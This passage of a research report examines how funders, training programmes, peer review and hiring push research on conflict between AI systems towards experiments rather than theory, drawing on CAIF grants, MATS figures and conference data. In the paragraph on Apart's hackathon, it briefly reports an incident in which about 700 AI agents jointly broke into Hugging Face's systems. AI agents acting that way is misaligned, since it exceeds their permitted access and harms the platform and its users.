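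If the funder's impressions of experiments were that unreliable, it would accept about 2.5 percent of them, compared with 1.3 percent of theory projects. The advantage for experiments would fall from ten to one to about two to one. The medical figure is an imperfect guide because it measures agreement among reviewers, who could all have been wrong together. But it suggests that the gap in the worked example is too large, at least when only one person reads each proposal. With about fourteen reviewers per proposal, as in this competition, the average score would be much more reliable than any single score.

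Reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal also gave it the lowest scores, roughly a point below those from reviewers whose research was furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more faults. When they ranked the proposals using only the closest experts' scores, the average proposal moved by about 32 places out of 150.

These results suggest that a game theorist could be tougher on bargaining theory than a machine-learning reviewer, even though the machine-learning reviewer is less familiar with it. But all the reviewers in the study were medical researchers at one university, and they probably had more in common with each other than a game theorist has with a machine-learning engineer.

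### How long recognition takes

Problems of judgement can continue after publication. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tracked citations to research articles published in 2001 across all disciplines in Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications. They treated an article as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier article since 1980 had cited together. A new pair counted for more if the two journals were rarely cited alongside the same third journals, which suggests that they belong to distant fields.

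*Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) had already summarised the results of the working paper, which covered 1,056,936 articles. Only 11 percent made any new combination. The researchers called an article highly novel if its novelty score was in the top 1 percent of its field. Over 14 years, a highly novel article had 40 percent higher odds of being among the most cited 1 percent in its field and year than a comparable article with no new combinations. Its citations were also harder to predict.

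Highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first three years after publication, but more likely from the fourth year onwards. Moderately novel articles had a significant advantage only when Wang and colleagues counted citations over at least nine years. Highly novel articles also appeared in journals with an 18 percent lower impact factor, a measure of how often other articles cite a journal's recent papers.

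A funder that looked at citations after two or three years would therefore underrate this research. In the funding model, the track record misleads the funder even though the funder eventually learns the true value of every project. A funder that checks too early could be misled even more about research that is slow to catch on. But citations measure attention, and an article can be widely cited without being right or useful.

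### Is theory novel?

Applying these studies to AI conflict requires treating novelty as a stand-in for theory, and it isn't a very good one. A paper that proves an original theorem about commitment would get a novelty score of zero if it cited only economics and game theory journals that researchers have cited together for decades. A study in which language models play bargaining games could easily score higher, because it might cite work on both machine learning and psychology.

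Wang and colleagues illustrated their measure with a laboratory study that was both highly creative and thoroughly empirical. Peter Klein and colleagues connected existing knowledge about valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, with separate research on how cells regulate their genes. They formed a hypothesis about what the drug acts on and confirmed it in a series of experiments. The paper cited 42 journals in the database, and 9 of the 861 possible pairs of journals were new.

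Wang and colleagues also point out that a breakthrough can come from a new instrument or observation without any unusual combination of earlier knowledge. Language models are arguably a new instrument for studying conflict, so some of the most important experiments might not count as novel either. Fontana and colleagues (2020), in *New and atypical combinations*, challenged the measure itself, along with an older indicator of novelty. They used 230,854 physics articles and compared the indicators with, among other things, a set of articles connected to Nobel Prizes and other milestones.

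The keyword measure in the medical study has a similar weakness. It would give a high score to an experiment on an unusual combination of topics and a low score to a mathematical proof on a familiar one.

Reviewers may lack a good standard for judging both novel research and theory, and the benefits of both may take years to appear, so the studies have some bearing on theory. They support the general worry that reviewers and citation counts can underrate valuable research, but they are weak evidence that either underrates theory in particular. Experiments on interacting language models may have faced the same bias when they were new.

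### Why tractable problems attract people

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth argues that tractable problems win the competition for attention within AI safety, an explanation that doesn't depend on how funders read proposals. People who attempt the hardest problems usually have little to show for it, and many give up or move to something easier. Those who choose easier problems get results they can publish and talk about. Newcomers learn what alignment research looks like from the people with results, and they choose similar problems.

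Easily judged research can win funding without anyone being cynical. Wentworth thinks people flinch away from the hard parts of alignment and then find reasons why an easier project will help. He also thinks AI companies prefer to listen to researchers who believe the problem is manageable, which gives those researchers more influence and resources. He proposes recruiting people with stronger technical skills, who he thinks would depend less on problems that are already easy to study.

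A commenter on the post connected this with funding. If good work can remain hard to judge for years, it is difficult to decide whom to support and to persuade others to support them. The commenter offered no solution.

A problem's tractability (how easy it is to solve) is easy to confuse with its legibility (how easy it is to judge a solution). A famous open problem in mathematics can be extremely hard and still very legible, because everyone will recognise a correct solution. The general bargaining problem in AI conflict is hard both to solve and to judge. Wentworth's argument is mostly about the difficulty of solving problems, while the funding model is only about the difficulty of judging solutions.

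This matters for the reply to Wentworth that I consider most serious, from a later review of *The Field of AI Alignment*. The reviewer argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is just sensible prioritisation. A year may be better spent on a moderately important problem that somebody can solve than on a very important one that nobody can make progress on. On this view, researchers who moved to tractable problems chose well, even if the problems they left behind matter more.

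The funding model can't settle this, because it assumes that theory and experiments are equally valuable on average. Suppose the funder judges both equally well, with an error variance of 0.25, but theory projects are worth one standard deviation less on average because so many of them fail. The funder then accepts 13 percent of experiments and 1.3 percent of theory projects, as before. Someone who saw only the acceptance rates couldn't tell whether the funder had missed a lot of good theory or had correctly judged that there was little.

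Another of the same reviewer's objections, credited to the alignment researcher Leo Gao, is that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that a field has failed because most of its output is unimpressive. It is less reassuring for AI conflict research, which has so few theorists that a line of research could end if two or three of them changed jobs.

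The reviewer also wrote that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of participants in MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, and that the field was still growing, including its more theoretical parts. The reviewer felt that Wentworth had mistaken a difference in taste for a failure of courage or ability. This is a fair objection to the claim about flinching, since anyone can accuse people who disagree with them of the same thing. Theorists might just as well be flinching from experiments that could show their models to be irrelevant. The objection doesn't affect the argument about visible results, which holds even if everyone involved is brave and very capable.

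A more sympathetic reviewer found the account of streetlighting insightful but doubted that researchers have to focus on the central problem. The reviewer thought that people with good judgement can do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity. If so, an experiment or theorem that somebody pursued because it looked interesting and feasible might still matter for conflict between AI systems.

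## What do funders of multi-agent safety research ask for and pay for?

CAIF, the charity that specialises in this field, mostly asks researchers to measure how AI systems cooperate, but also asks for theory that would help them do so. About half the money in its published grants went to experiments and a little over a quarter to theory. CAIF's preferences only partly explain this split, because in 2024 it couldn't find enough good proposals to spend half its budget. Several larger funders pay for plenty of theory, but very little of it concerns conflict between AI systems.

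### What CAIF asked for in 2025

CAIF kept its 2024 calls as broad as it could, but for 2025 it named eight research areas. It ranked two of them above the rest, according to *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, Caltech's notice to its own researchers. One is evaluating capabilities that matter for cooperation, and the other is evaluating propensities such as spite, vengefulness or attachment to a particular idea of fairness.

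CAIF invited theorists into both areas, although that ranking looks like a preference for experiments. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, CAIF asks for definitions, rigorous arguments about whether a propensity is desirable, and theoretical work on how training could produce it. Punitiveness shows why measuring a propensity also takes theory. CAIF notes that the same propensity can support cooperation in one context and lead to conflict in another, so a benchmark score for punitiveness means little until someone has worked out in which contexts it does each. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, CAIF also asks for theory on how cooperation changes when agents have unequal abilities or limited rationality.

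Still, this is mostly theory meant to support measurement. The questions in Clifton's agenda fit better into a lower-ranked area, which CAIF describes in *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*. CAIF wants work in this area to find secure ways for agents to make commitments and contracts, and it rules out work that assumes somebody controls how every agent is built. Where agents reward or penalise one another, it prefers methods that form an equilibrium if everyone adopts them and still work if some agents don't. Clifton's sketch of milder commitments faces much the same problem. A theorist working on that problem could have applied, but not under either of CAIF's top priorities.

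CAIF also explains in *Research Grants 2025* (2025) how it judges whether research will matter for future AI. It is wary of work that depends heavily on features of current systems that are likely to change. That concern should apply to bargaining games run on this year's language models, yet CAIF's example is theoretical analysis that makes "very restrictive assumptions" and is unlikely to generalise. One example is weak evidence of bias against theory, especially since the criticism is fair for some game theory and CAIF elsewhere tells experimenters to justify why their results should hold for more advanced agents.

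The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) judges research areas by importance, neglectedness and tractability. By including tractability, it openly favours areas where progress is likely. But neglectedness should often favour theory. If experiments on interacting language models will multiply whether or not CAIF pays for them, a charity that wants to fund work that wouldn't otherwise happen has a reason to look elsewhere. CAIF also says it cares about improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer, although its 2025 call limited projects to two years.

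### The money CAIF didn't spend

CAIF held four rounds of applications in 2024 and funded three proposals for a total of about £660,000. According to *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, this was less than half of what it had budgeted. Two more proposals, worth about £170,000, were awaiting revision. Funding both would have brought spending to at most 63 percent of the budget.

A large majority of the applications to CAIF were out of scope, and many of the others didn't match its priorities. CAIF accepted no proposals without conditions or revisions. Several applicants whom it rejected but encouraged to resubmit never did.

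More than half the budget went unspent, so no experiment took money from a theory project that CAIF would otherwise have funded that year. CAIF could also have funded a good enough proposal on commitment races. The simplest version of the incentive account, in which experiments and theory compete for the same scarce money, therefore doesn't fit that year's grants.

I think the most likely reason for the shortage of good proposals in 2024 is that few people were both able to do this research and looking for a grant. A narrow preference for evaluation doesn't explain the shortage well, because CAIF had deliberately made its scope inclusive that year and added the two priority areas later. Still, what counts as a good proposal depends on the funder, and a strict or uneven standard could have produced the same shortfall. CAIF hasn't said how many of the rejected proposals were theoretical, and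 some theorists may not have applied because they expected to be rejected.

CAIF itself blamed poor communication of its priorities, and it had done little outreach. It also had too few people to judge proposals. Reviewing took a lot of senior staff time, and most outside experts were volunteers with other priorities.

CAIF's remedy could put theorists at a disadvantage. Applicants now begin with a pre-proposal of up to two pages, and CAIF planned to cut the resources it spends on early stages by about 40 percent, accepting that it would mistakenly reject a few more good ideas. It thought exceptional proposals were unlikely to be lost this way "as these tend to be easily identified". In the previous section's funding model, this holds for experiments but not for theory. Two pages may be enough to describe an experiment but not to persuade a reviewer that an unfamiliar model of bargaining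 is worth building.

Under the new process, applicants who reach the second stage get detailed comments from reviewers and can reply and revise, which should help when a reviewer has misunderstood an idea. CAIF also said it could now be more forgiving about missing technical detail in the first stage. This might suit a theorist who has a sharp question but no proof yet.

### Where CAIF's grants went

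The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF, 2024) lists 12 grants that began between 2021 and 2024, and CAIF (2025) lists five more. Four other grants from 2025 were still unpublished that July. The categories in the table are this report's own, based on CAIF's short summaries of each project. Amounts in other currencies are converted to dollars at $1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and ten Swedish kronor to the dollar.

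| Kind of work | Grants | Approximate amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal theory | 4 | $1.05 million | 28% |
| Learning algorithms | 5 | $0.65 million | 18% |
| Experiments on models or people | 6 | $1.75 million | 47% |
| Other | 2 | $0.25 million | 7% |

The largest theory grant, $500,000, went to Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University. Joseph Halpern at Cornell received about $124,000 to define intention, including the shared intention of a group. The other two theory grants fund Wolfram Barfuss's work on when large groups of learning agents cooperate spontaneously and Ariel Procaccia's work on how an AI system should combine the preferences of many people.

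The grants for experiments included $500,000 to a Stanford team to build models of how people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another, and to test those models on human participants. Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine received $450,000 to study cooperation and negotiation in language models. Smaller grants went to CLR, to study how AI models acquire goals such as spite, and to Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to measure how well AI systems can coerce others.

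Several of these placements are doubtful:

- Barfuss studies reinforcement learning, so his grant could go under learning algorithms.
- Procaccia's project will produce algorithms as well as theory, and people will assess the results.
- A Harvard project by Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes, here under learning algorithms, aims to advance both theory and algorithms.
- Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman's grant for measuring cooperation, here under experiments, may involve as much work on definitions as on data. The same is true of Hatz's.
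- A contest for cooperative agents, here under learning algorithms, was also meant to produce a benchmark.
- A project on humanitarian negotiations, here under "other", combines learning algorithms with tests on real negotiators.

Theory's share falls to 17 percent if only Conitzer's and Halpern's grants count as theory. If every doubtful case with some theory in it counts, the share rises to 43 percent and exceeds that of experiments. The exact split is therefore not very reliable.

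The change over time is larger. Three of the seven grants that began by 2023 were for theory, and they received half the money. Of the ten that began later, only Procaccia's was for theory, and it received 11 percent. His project is also about fitting one AI system to a group of people, which is a different problem from how AI systems bargain with one another. The closest later work is Gerstgrasser and Parkes's, on games in which one player commits to a strategy and the others respond.

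FOCAL alone accounts for over 60 percent of the early theory money, so this trend depends heavily on one decision. The trend also began before CAIF announced its 2025 priorities. The list of grants is chronological, and the last two entries at the end of 2024 were Chakraborty and Wellman's project and another on how cooperative norms emerge among AI agents. So CAIF probably chose mainly empirical work in the year when its scope was widest. It may have received few theory proposals, or its reviewers may have preferred experiments without being told to.

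Measuring by money understates the amount of theory work, because theory costs less. The average experimental grant was about $290,000, compared with about $180,000 for the theory grants other than FOCAL's. The money CAIF left unspent in 2024 would have covered at least six two-year projects at the size of Halpern's grant, which would be a big change for a field with so few theorists.

CAIF has had far less trouble attracting people to contests. The one in the table cost about $134,000, offered $10,000 in prizes, and drew 672 submissions from 117 teams. A second contest in 2024 drew 878 submissions from 197 participants (Tilli, 2025, *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*). Entering a contest is much less work than planning a two-year project, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many people could win a grant. A contest of this kind also needs an agreed way to score entries. Organisers can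 write one for agents playing a simulated game, but it is hard to see how they could score a new definition of fairness.

### A lab instead of a project

CAIF called the FOCAL grant its first major one. In its *Announcements*, CAIF said that its backer, the Center on Emerging Risk Research (since renamed Macroscopic Ventures), would provide another $3 million, a much larger sum than the grant itself. If this money belongs in the count, theory's share of the total rises from 28 to 60 percent, which is evidence against any claim that the people behind CAIF never valued theory.

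The two sums also show one way to fund work that outsiders find hard to judge. FOCAL's purpose was to create game theory suited to advanced AI agents, which is far too broad for a project milestone. CAIF's share ran from 2021 to 2025 and supported a lab, with room for postdoctoral researchers, doctoral students, workshops and visitors. The funders were backing Conitzer's judgement about which theorems to try, an arrangement closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed salary than to a bonus for results. It would not have met CAIF's 2025 rules, which set a two-year limit.

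A funder that backs a person has to know whom to back. Conitzer already had a strong reputation, and CAIF now lists him as an adviser. Its other advisers include Jaques and Jakob Foerster, whose Oxford lab received one of the first grants, and it lists another grantee as an affiliate. These four grants account for about a third of the money in the published list. Some of these people may have taken their roles after receiving the grants, and CAIF has rules for conflicts of interest. These grantees include experimenters as well as theorists, but such ties may matter more for theorists, because an unknown experimenter can at least point to a convincing pilot study.

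### The joint call of June 2026

In June 2026 CAIF launched a funding call with Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic organisation), Google DeepMind and ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research. CAIF's announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), gives the total as up to $10 million, nearly three times the value of all 17 grants above. The partners planned to name the winners in autumn 2026 but don't appear to have done so by early December, so the call is evidence of what they want but not yet of what they will fund.

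Testbeds are first on the agenda. These are simulated settings in which agents interact and researchers can measure and compare their behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners call the lack of realistic, reproducible testbeds "the first major bottleneck", because without them progress on the other topics is hard to evaluate or compare. This is openly an argument from legibility, and a sensible one, since two groups with rival ways of detecting collusion need a common setting to try them in. The partners also want builders to be able to say under what conditions people should trust a testbed's results, which addresses the usual complaint about external validity.

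The argument is less convincing for theory that doesn't predict anything about current models. For example, a proof that two procedures for dividing a prize can't both be fair doesn't require a simulated marketplace. The partners expect work on the later topics to build on the earlier ones, but they don't say where such a proof would fit.

Besides testbeds, the call covers the science of agent networks, infrastructure for agents, and oversight. A few of the 13 example directions across these three topics are plainly open to theorists. One is to formally define collective agency, where a group of agents behaves like a single agent with its own goals. According to the call, some existing definitions would require an infeasible number of observations and experiments to apply, so new ones must be usable in realistic settings. Another is to find ways to make credible commitments without an outside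 enforcer, for instance by delegating to a simpler agent whose code others can check. The partners are especially interested in mutually conditional commitments, where each side binds itself only if the other does, which is very close to the work on commitment and program games at CLR. A third direction concerns mechanism design, the study of how to choose rules so that self-interested agents produce good outcomes.

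The call has a place for theory, usually combined with experiments. In the part on agent networks, the partners say they especially want work that "combines theoretical insight with empirical evaluation" in realistic settings. A game theorist who can find a collaborator to run models is well placed. None of the call's research directions covers a two-year theoretical project on why agents with different ideas of fairness fail to agree, although the partners welcome other topics that serve the agenda's goals.

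Some of the selection criteria don't favour experiments. One is whether the work can produce insight that generalises, and another is whether a market or coordination failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. A general theory of bargaining would do well on both. The criterion on milestones is harder for theorists to meet, and it matters more when funding is paid in stages. The Cooperative AI Foundation explains that Schmidt Sciences usually pays for large multi-year projects one year at a time, and that later payments depend on progress towards the goals in the proposal. If a theorist spends the first year discovering that the planned theorem is false, the result could be very valuable but hard to present as progress towards those goals. An experimenter whose models behave unexpectedly still has a dataset and probably a paper to report.

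Smaller projects, worth up to $300,000, are meant to be exploratory and may suit theorists better. The other partners could also pay on different terms.

### Other funders

Two smaller funders lean in opposite directions. In its *Safe Multi-Agent Scenarios* call, the Foresight Institute is particularly interested in prototypes and early demonstrations, such as agents that can find and enforce mutually beneficial deals, though its past grants include some mathematical work on agents that are part of their own environment. In *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $244,000 for a network of researchers in agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised agents. Part of this was for work on algorithm design. The fund's main track recommended nothing for that work and a separate track recommended $64,000, so a theorist's chances can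 evidently depend a lot on who judges the application.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a far larger funder of AI safety. It has encouraged measurement for years. In 2023 it asked for benchmarks for language-model agents, and it later called for further benchmarks for capabilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe. Those calls alone would suggest that it has little interest in theory.

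Then in July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines alignment theory with rigorous experiments and uses AI to speed up both. Its chief executive called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant is more than ten times CAIF's founding commitment. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs, and the process took six weeks from the first conversation.

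Resolution defends theory by arguing that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" when deciding which automated research is promising. It treats theory as the easier kind of work to check, which reverses the usual argument about legibility. Both arguments can be right, since a proof can be easy to check even when its relevance is hard to judge. Coefficient Giving could judge Resolution by its founders' records as well as its research plan, because the founders include Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Resolution hasn't said how much of the money will go to theory, or announced any work on conflict between AI systems.

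The UK AISI's Alignment Project is another sign that funders will pay for theory. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The project has £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists support for conceptual work outside the big AI companies as one of OpenAI's reasons for contributing. The grantees include mathematicians, learning theorists and economists. For example, Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems, including what to let them remember or make them forget.

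CAIF struggled to find three proposals it could accept, while UK AISI's Alignment Project turned away more than 700. The comparison is imperfect because the Alignment Project covers a much wider subject and has a government institute behind it. It does suggest that some excellent economic theorists will work on AI if a well-known funder with a lot of money asks them. Their topics then depend on the call for proposals, which in this case was about alignment.

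ARIA has gone further in paying for mathematics. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme includes at least 18 theory projects, some now closed, in subjects such as category theory and probability. ARIA's *Funded projects* page for the programme describes the intended result as a dissertation-length definition of formal languages for modelling the world and checking that AI systems meet a specification. Bargaining theorists don't yet have a target like this, which outsiders can understand even though few of them could judge the mathematics.

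ARIA's other relevant programme, Scaling Trust, has nearly £50 million and is directly about agents that act for different people. ARIA planned to fund more groups for theory than for tools. Its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* lists four to six teams to build tools, and three research centres plus another four to 12 teams for fundamental research. Each centre would receive £2 million to £3 million, according to *ARIA Scaling Trust*, a notice on a business advice website.

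The first group of grantees looks quite different. ARIA's *Funded projects* page for Scaling Trust lists seven tooling projects, more than the agency had planned, and two initial theory teams. The theory teams work on cryptography and complexity theory, including models that learn to give checkable proofs with their answers. ARIA is still accepting applications and awards grants every quarter, so the balance may change. Theorists might also need longer to assemble a research centre than engineers need to propose a tool. So far, though, ARIA has supported less of this research than it intended, as CAIF did in 2024, and ARIA's shortfall is clearly in theory.

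## How do publishing, training and hiring affect the choice between theory and experiment?

Training programmes push new researchers towards experiments more than publishing does. They have far more mentors for experimental work, and many last only two or three months. Reviewers don't seem to judge theory more harshly, although theory papers get fewer citations. Hiring probably favours experimenters too, but there is little evidence of this.

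Suppose a doctoral student can prove theorems and write code, and is interested in the game of Chicken from the start of this report. The student could prove a theorem about whether two agents with different ideas of a fair split can make commitments that keep them from colliding, or run an experiment to measure how often language models collide in the same game.

### Finding a supervisor

The student might first apply to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers that places about 120 fellows per cohort. Fellows join a "stream", a mentor or group with its own research topics. For winter 2027, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists about 37 streams under its empirical track and six under theory. Four of the six are also listed as empirical, so the only purely theoretical streams are those of the Alignment Research Center and Richard Ngo.

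Neither project clearly fits its MATS track. MATS describes the theory track as research on the principles of agency, alignment and safe reasoning, and its examples of empirical work include interpretability and red-teaming but not negotiation between models. Still, the student is more likely to find a mentor willing to take a project outside their usual area among the 37 empirical streams than among the six theory streams.

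Plenty of applicants are interested in theory. These figures for the summer 2026 cohort come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*:

| | Interested in empirical work | Interested in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,683 | 687 |
| Reached the final stage | 638 | 229 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 147 | 75 |
| Offered a place | 107 | 36 |

MATS streams ranked 11 percent of the applicants interested in theory and 9 percent of those interested in empirical work. But only 48 percent of the ranked theory applicants got an offer, compared with 73 percent of the empirical ones. That could mean there were too few places for good theorists, but it is hard to be sure because applicants could choose several tracks. MATS made only 126 offers in total, so at least 17 of the 36 theory applicants who got offers had also chosen empirical work, and some of them may have joined experimental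 projects.

Universities have many more potential supervisors for the theorem than for the experiment. ACM EC's *EC 2026 Accepted Papers* lists 290 papers, most of them theoretical, from the main annual meeting on economics and computation. The several hundred researchers who wrote them work on auctions, matching markets, voting, fair division and the difficulty of computing equilibria, and many could check a proof about commitment in the game of Chicken.

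Few of them seem to be working on conflict between AI systems, though. None of the 290 titles contains the word "bargaining". Two are explicitly about AI safety or alignment, one on contracts when a developer's safety effort can't be observed and the other on delegating to an AI whose alignment is unknown. Titles are a crude guide, and a paper on equilibrium might be useful for AI conflict even if it wasn't written for that purpose. But the student would probably have to propose the question and persuade a supervisor that it was worth a thesis chapter.

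### Finishing something in ten weeks

The autumn 2026 MATS cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December, just under ten weeks, and CLR's summer fellowship lasts eight. Students can scale down an experiment to fit that time. If they fall behind, they can test three models instead of eight, or drop the condition in which each side sees the other's commitments, and still have something to report. They will also know within a few weeks whether the set-up works, especially now that coding agents can write much of the software.

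A theorem is harder to scale down. The student could prove it for a special case, such as agents who disagree only slightly about fairness, but that may leave out the difficulty that made the problem interesting. After eight weeks, they may have only failed attempts to present. This argument is based on how the work is done, and completion rates for each kind of project would be better evidence.

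The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) does leave room for slower work. According to its *Summer Research Fellowship 2026*, many fellows are there mainly to learn and find out whether the research suits them, and the fellowship's length is flexible for exceptional candidates. CLR invited conceptual projects on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), including one on when an AI would individually prefer to use them. But it was "particularly interested" in people who wanted to do empirical work, and most of the fellows it took worked on personas. It had already advertised its 2025 fellowship as a chance to do empirical AI safety research.

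Weekend events leave even less time for the work. Apart Research's *Swarm Alignment Hackathon* (2026) gave teams three days in November to produce a report on risks from groups of AI agents. Its four tracks matched the four topics of CAIF's joint funding call. Entrants had to submit a PDF but not code, so they could submit a proof, but the suggested projects were a testbed, a study of how groups of agents organise, a stress test and a monitor.

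Apart also gave a good scientific reason for this emphasis. Researchers used to study the risks of interacting agents mostly in theory, but they now have records of real incidents. In July 2026, for example, about 700 OpenAI agents jointly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A student may choose to study those records because there is something new to learn from them. The choice also has career benefits, because Apart offered selected teams mentoring and a faster route into its longer fellowship.

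CAIF's summer school suggests that a short programme doesn't have to favour experiments. It brought 45 people to Toronto for five days in August 2026, and teams could propose a conceptual, theoretical, empirical or policy project, or a research tool. The winning proposal, described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026), was a bargaining theory project on whether changing what two agents know could produce SPIs in a game played only once. The best poster award went to a set of evaluations and datasets, but one of the runners-up was about using verifiable commitments to achieve SPIs.

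These teams had to deliver a proposal, while most programmes require a result. Five days is enough to state a good theoretical question and explain why the answer would matter. The prizes also show how small this circle is. Nathaniel Sauerberg, Oesterheld's co-author on the SPI paper mentioned earlier, was on the winning team and also presented the SPI poster. His teammate Akash Agrawal won the other runner-up prize.

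Doctoral funding gives theorists more time. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which couldn't find enough fundable proposals in 2024, received 240 applications for its 2026 PhD fellowship and chose 14 people. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) briefly describes each fellow's research. Kiriaki Fragkia works on learning theory and algorithmic game theory, and Michelle Si works on formal accounts of consensus. Alistair Letcher, who trained in pure mathematics, and Tianyi Qiu, who describes his research as both empirical and theoretical, are harder to classify. Most of the other ten build, test or simulate AI systems.

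The best-ranked fellows can also receive up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years, which gives them time to try another theorem if one fails. CAIF selects them partly on academic record and commitment to the field, so it relies less on a promise of quick results.

Theorists also need very little computing. MATS offers each fellow a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 worth of computing, so the computing budget for one experimenter would more than cover another fellow's stipend. If programmes chose purely on cost, they would take more theorists, but they seem to be short of people who can supervise theorists.

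### Getting past the reviewers

The evidence doesn't support the usual claim that experiments are easier to publish, if that means a better chance of acceptance. A language-model experiment would normally go to one of the three big machine-learning conferences, which are crowded. Submissions to ICLR (2026) rose from 11,603 to 19,525 in a year, and the acceptance rate fell from 32 to 27 percent. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661 papers, also about 27 percent. NeurIPS accepted just under 25 percent in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

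ICLR accepted 27 percent of submissions, or 39 percent excluding the 5,042 papers that authors withdrew before a decision. Many authors presumably withdrew because their reviews were negative, so 27 percent is the better guide for someone deciding whether to submit.

Theory can do well at the same conferences. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025), a study of automated reviewing, reports that human reviewers accepted 50 percent of the ICLR 2024 papers on learning theory and 32 percent of those on robotics. Learning theory is a different subject from bargaining, and theorists may submit only their stronger papers to ICLR. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a general prejudice against proofs.

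The language model would have accepted only 12 percent of the learning-theory papers. If conferences rely on automated reviewers with the same problem, theorists could lose their advantage. The study suggested that language models are weak at difficult mathematics, but today's models are much better at it, so the gap may already be smaller.

Acceptance rates also vary by topic. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) covers 146 topics at ICLR from 2021 to 2026, with acceptance rates from 18 percent for recognition to 46 percent for radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes. Both topics are largely experimental, so a student worried about acceptance would gain more by choosing an experimental topic with a high acceptance rate than by avoiding theory.

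The theorem would more naturally go to EC, or to AAMAS or AAAI, where CLR published some of its formal work. EC's decisions came faster than NeurIPS's schedule allows in 2026. EC took papers until 9 February, sent first-round decisions on 26 March and sent final ones on 18 May, 14 weeks after the deadline. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* gives a deadline of 6 May and a decision date of 24 September, 20 weeks later. But a rejected experimenter can try another of the big three within months, while EC meets only once a year.

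The two sets of venues also overlap in what they accept. EC accepted a paper on collusion by language models and another with experimental evidence from coordination games. ICML chose a paper on equilibria in first-price auctions as a spotlight, according to Aarhus University's *Major success at ICML 2026 with 13 accepted papers*. One spotlight isn't enough to judge how game theory fares at ICML in general, but the student wouldn't be excluded for writing a proof.

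Researchers may still be able to publish more by running experiments, because they can finish more of them. Newcomers can't take full advantage of this at ICLR, which for 2027 limits "new authors" to one paper and everyone else to 20. Other people can rerun an experiment, but reviewers make little use of this. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) notes that ICLR's reviewers read papers that report benchmark results but don't rerun the benchmarks.

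The clearest publishing advantage for experiments is in citations after acceptance. *Impact Factors for Computer Science Conferences* (2023) counted citations in 2022 to papers from the previous two years' conferences. AI papers averaged about 24 citations, and computer science theory papers about 8. An area's average was strongly related to how many papers its conferences accepted, so the gap may come largely from the number of people available to cite each paper. Even so, an employer who compares raw citation counts would underrate theorists.

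The student could also skip peer review and post the theorem on a forum, as CLR did with some of its recent bargaining theory. Posting is quick, and the few people who work on the problem will probably see it. But an employer outside the field would have no referee's opinion to rely on, which is a bigger disadvantage for a proof than for an experiment with a striking graph.

### Getting a job

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is the clearest case of an employer in this field that wants experimenters. Its hiring plan for 2026 had no post for bargaining theory, and it had already recruited Daniel Tan from its 2025 fellowship to join its empirical team. When employers hire their own fellows in this way, a preference for experiments at the training stage carries over into the permanent staff.

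The research that AI companies and government safety institutes offer to supervise is a rough guide to the kind of researchers they hire. In its winter 2027 list, MATS has streams from Anthropic, UK AISI, Apollo Research and Redwood Research under the empirical track, and none from these organisations under theory. But mentors want help with their current projects, which may require different skills from those their employers look for in permanent staff. MATS also reports that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but this figure combines theorists and experimenters.

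The stronger claim, that AI companies and institutes don't want bargaining theorists at all, rests on anecdotes, and there are also anecdotes against it. Oesterheld, whose work on program games and SPIs is among the most theoretical in the field, appeared at CAIF's summer school as a researcher at Redwood. He proposed two research directions. One was to find interventions that help even when no one can predict which equilibrium agents will choose. The other was to improve how language models reason about problems such as fair bargaining, partly through better datasets and benchmarks. An established theorist can evidently find a job at an organisation better known for experiments, though the same may not be true of a student with one unpublished theorem.

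Technology companies employ game theorists. Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote three of the 290 papers at ACM EC, and Google Research and Microsoft also appear repeatedly as affiliations. Two of the DeepMind papers are about software that bids for advertising. So learning game theory isn't necessarily a bad career move, but the jobs it leads to may have little to do with preventing conflict between AI systems.

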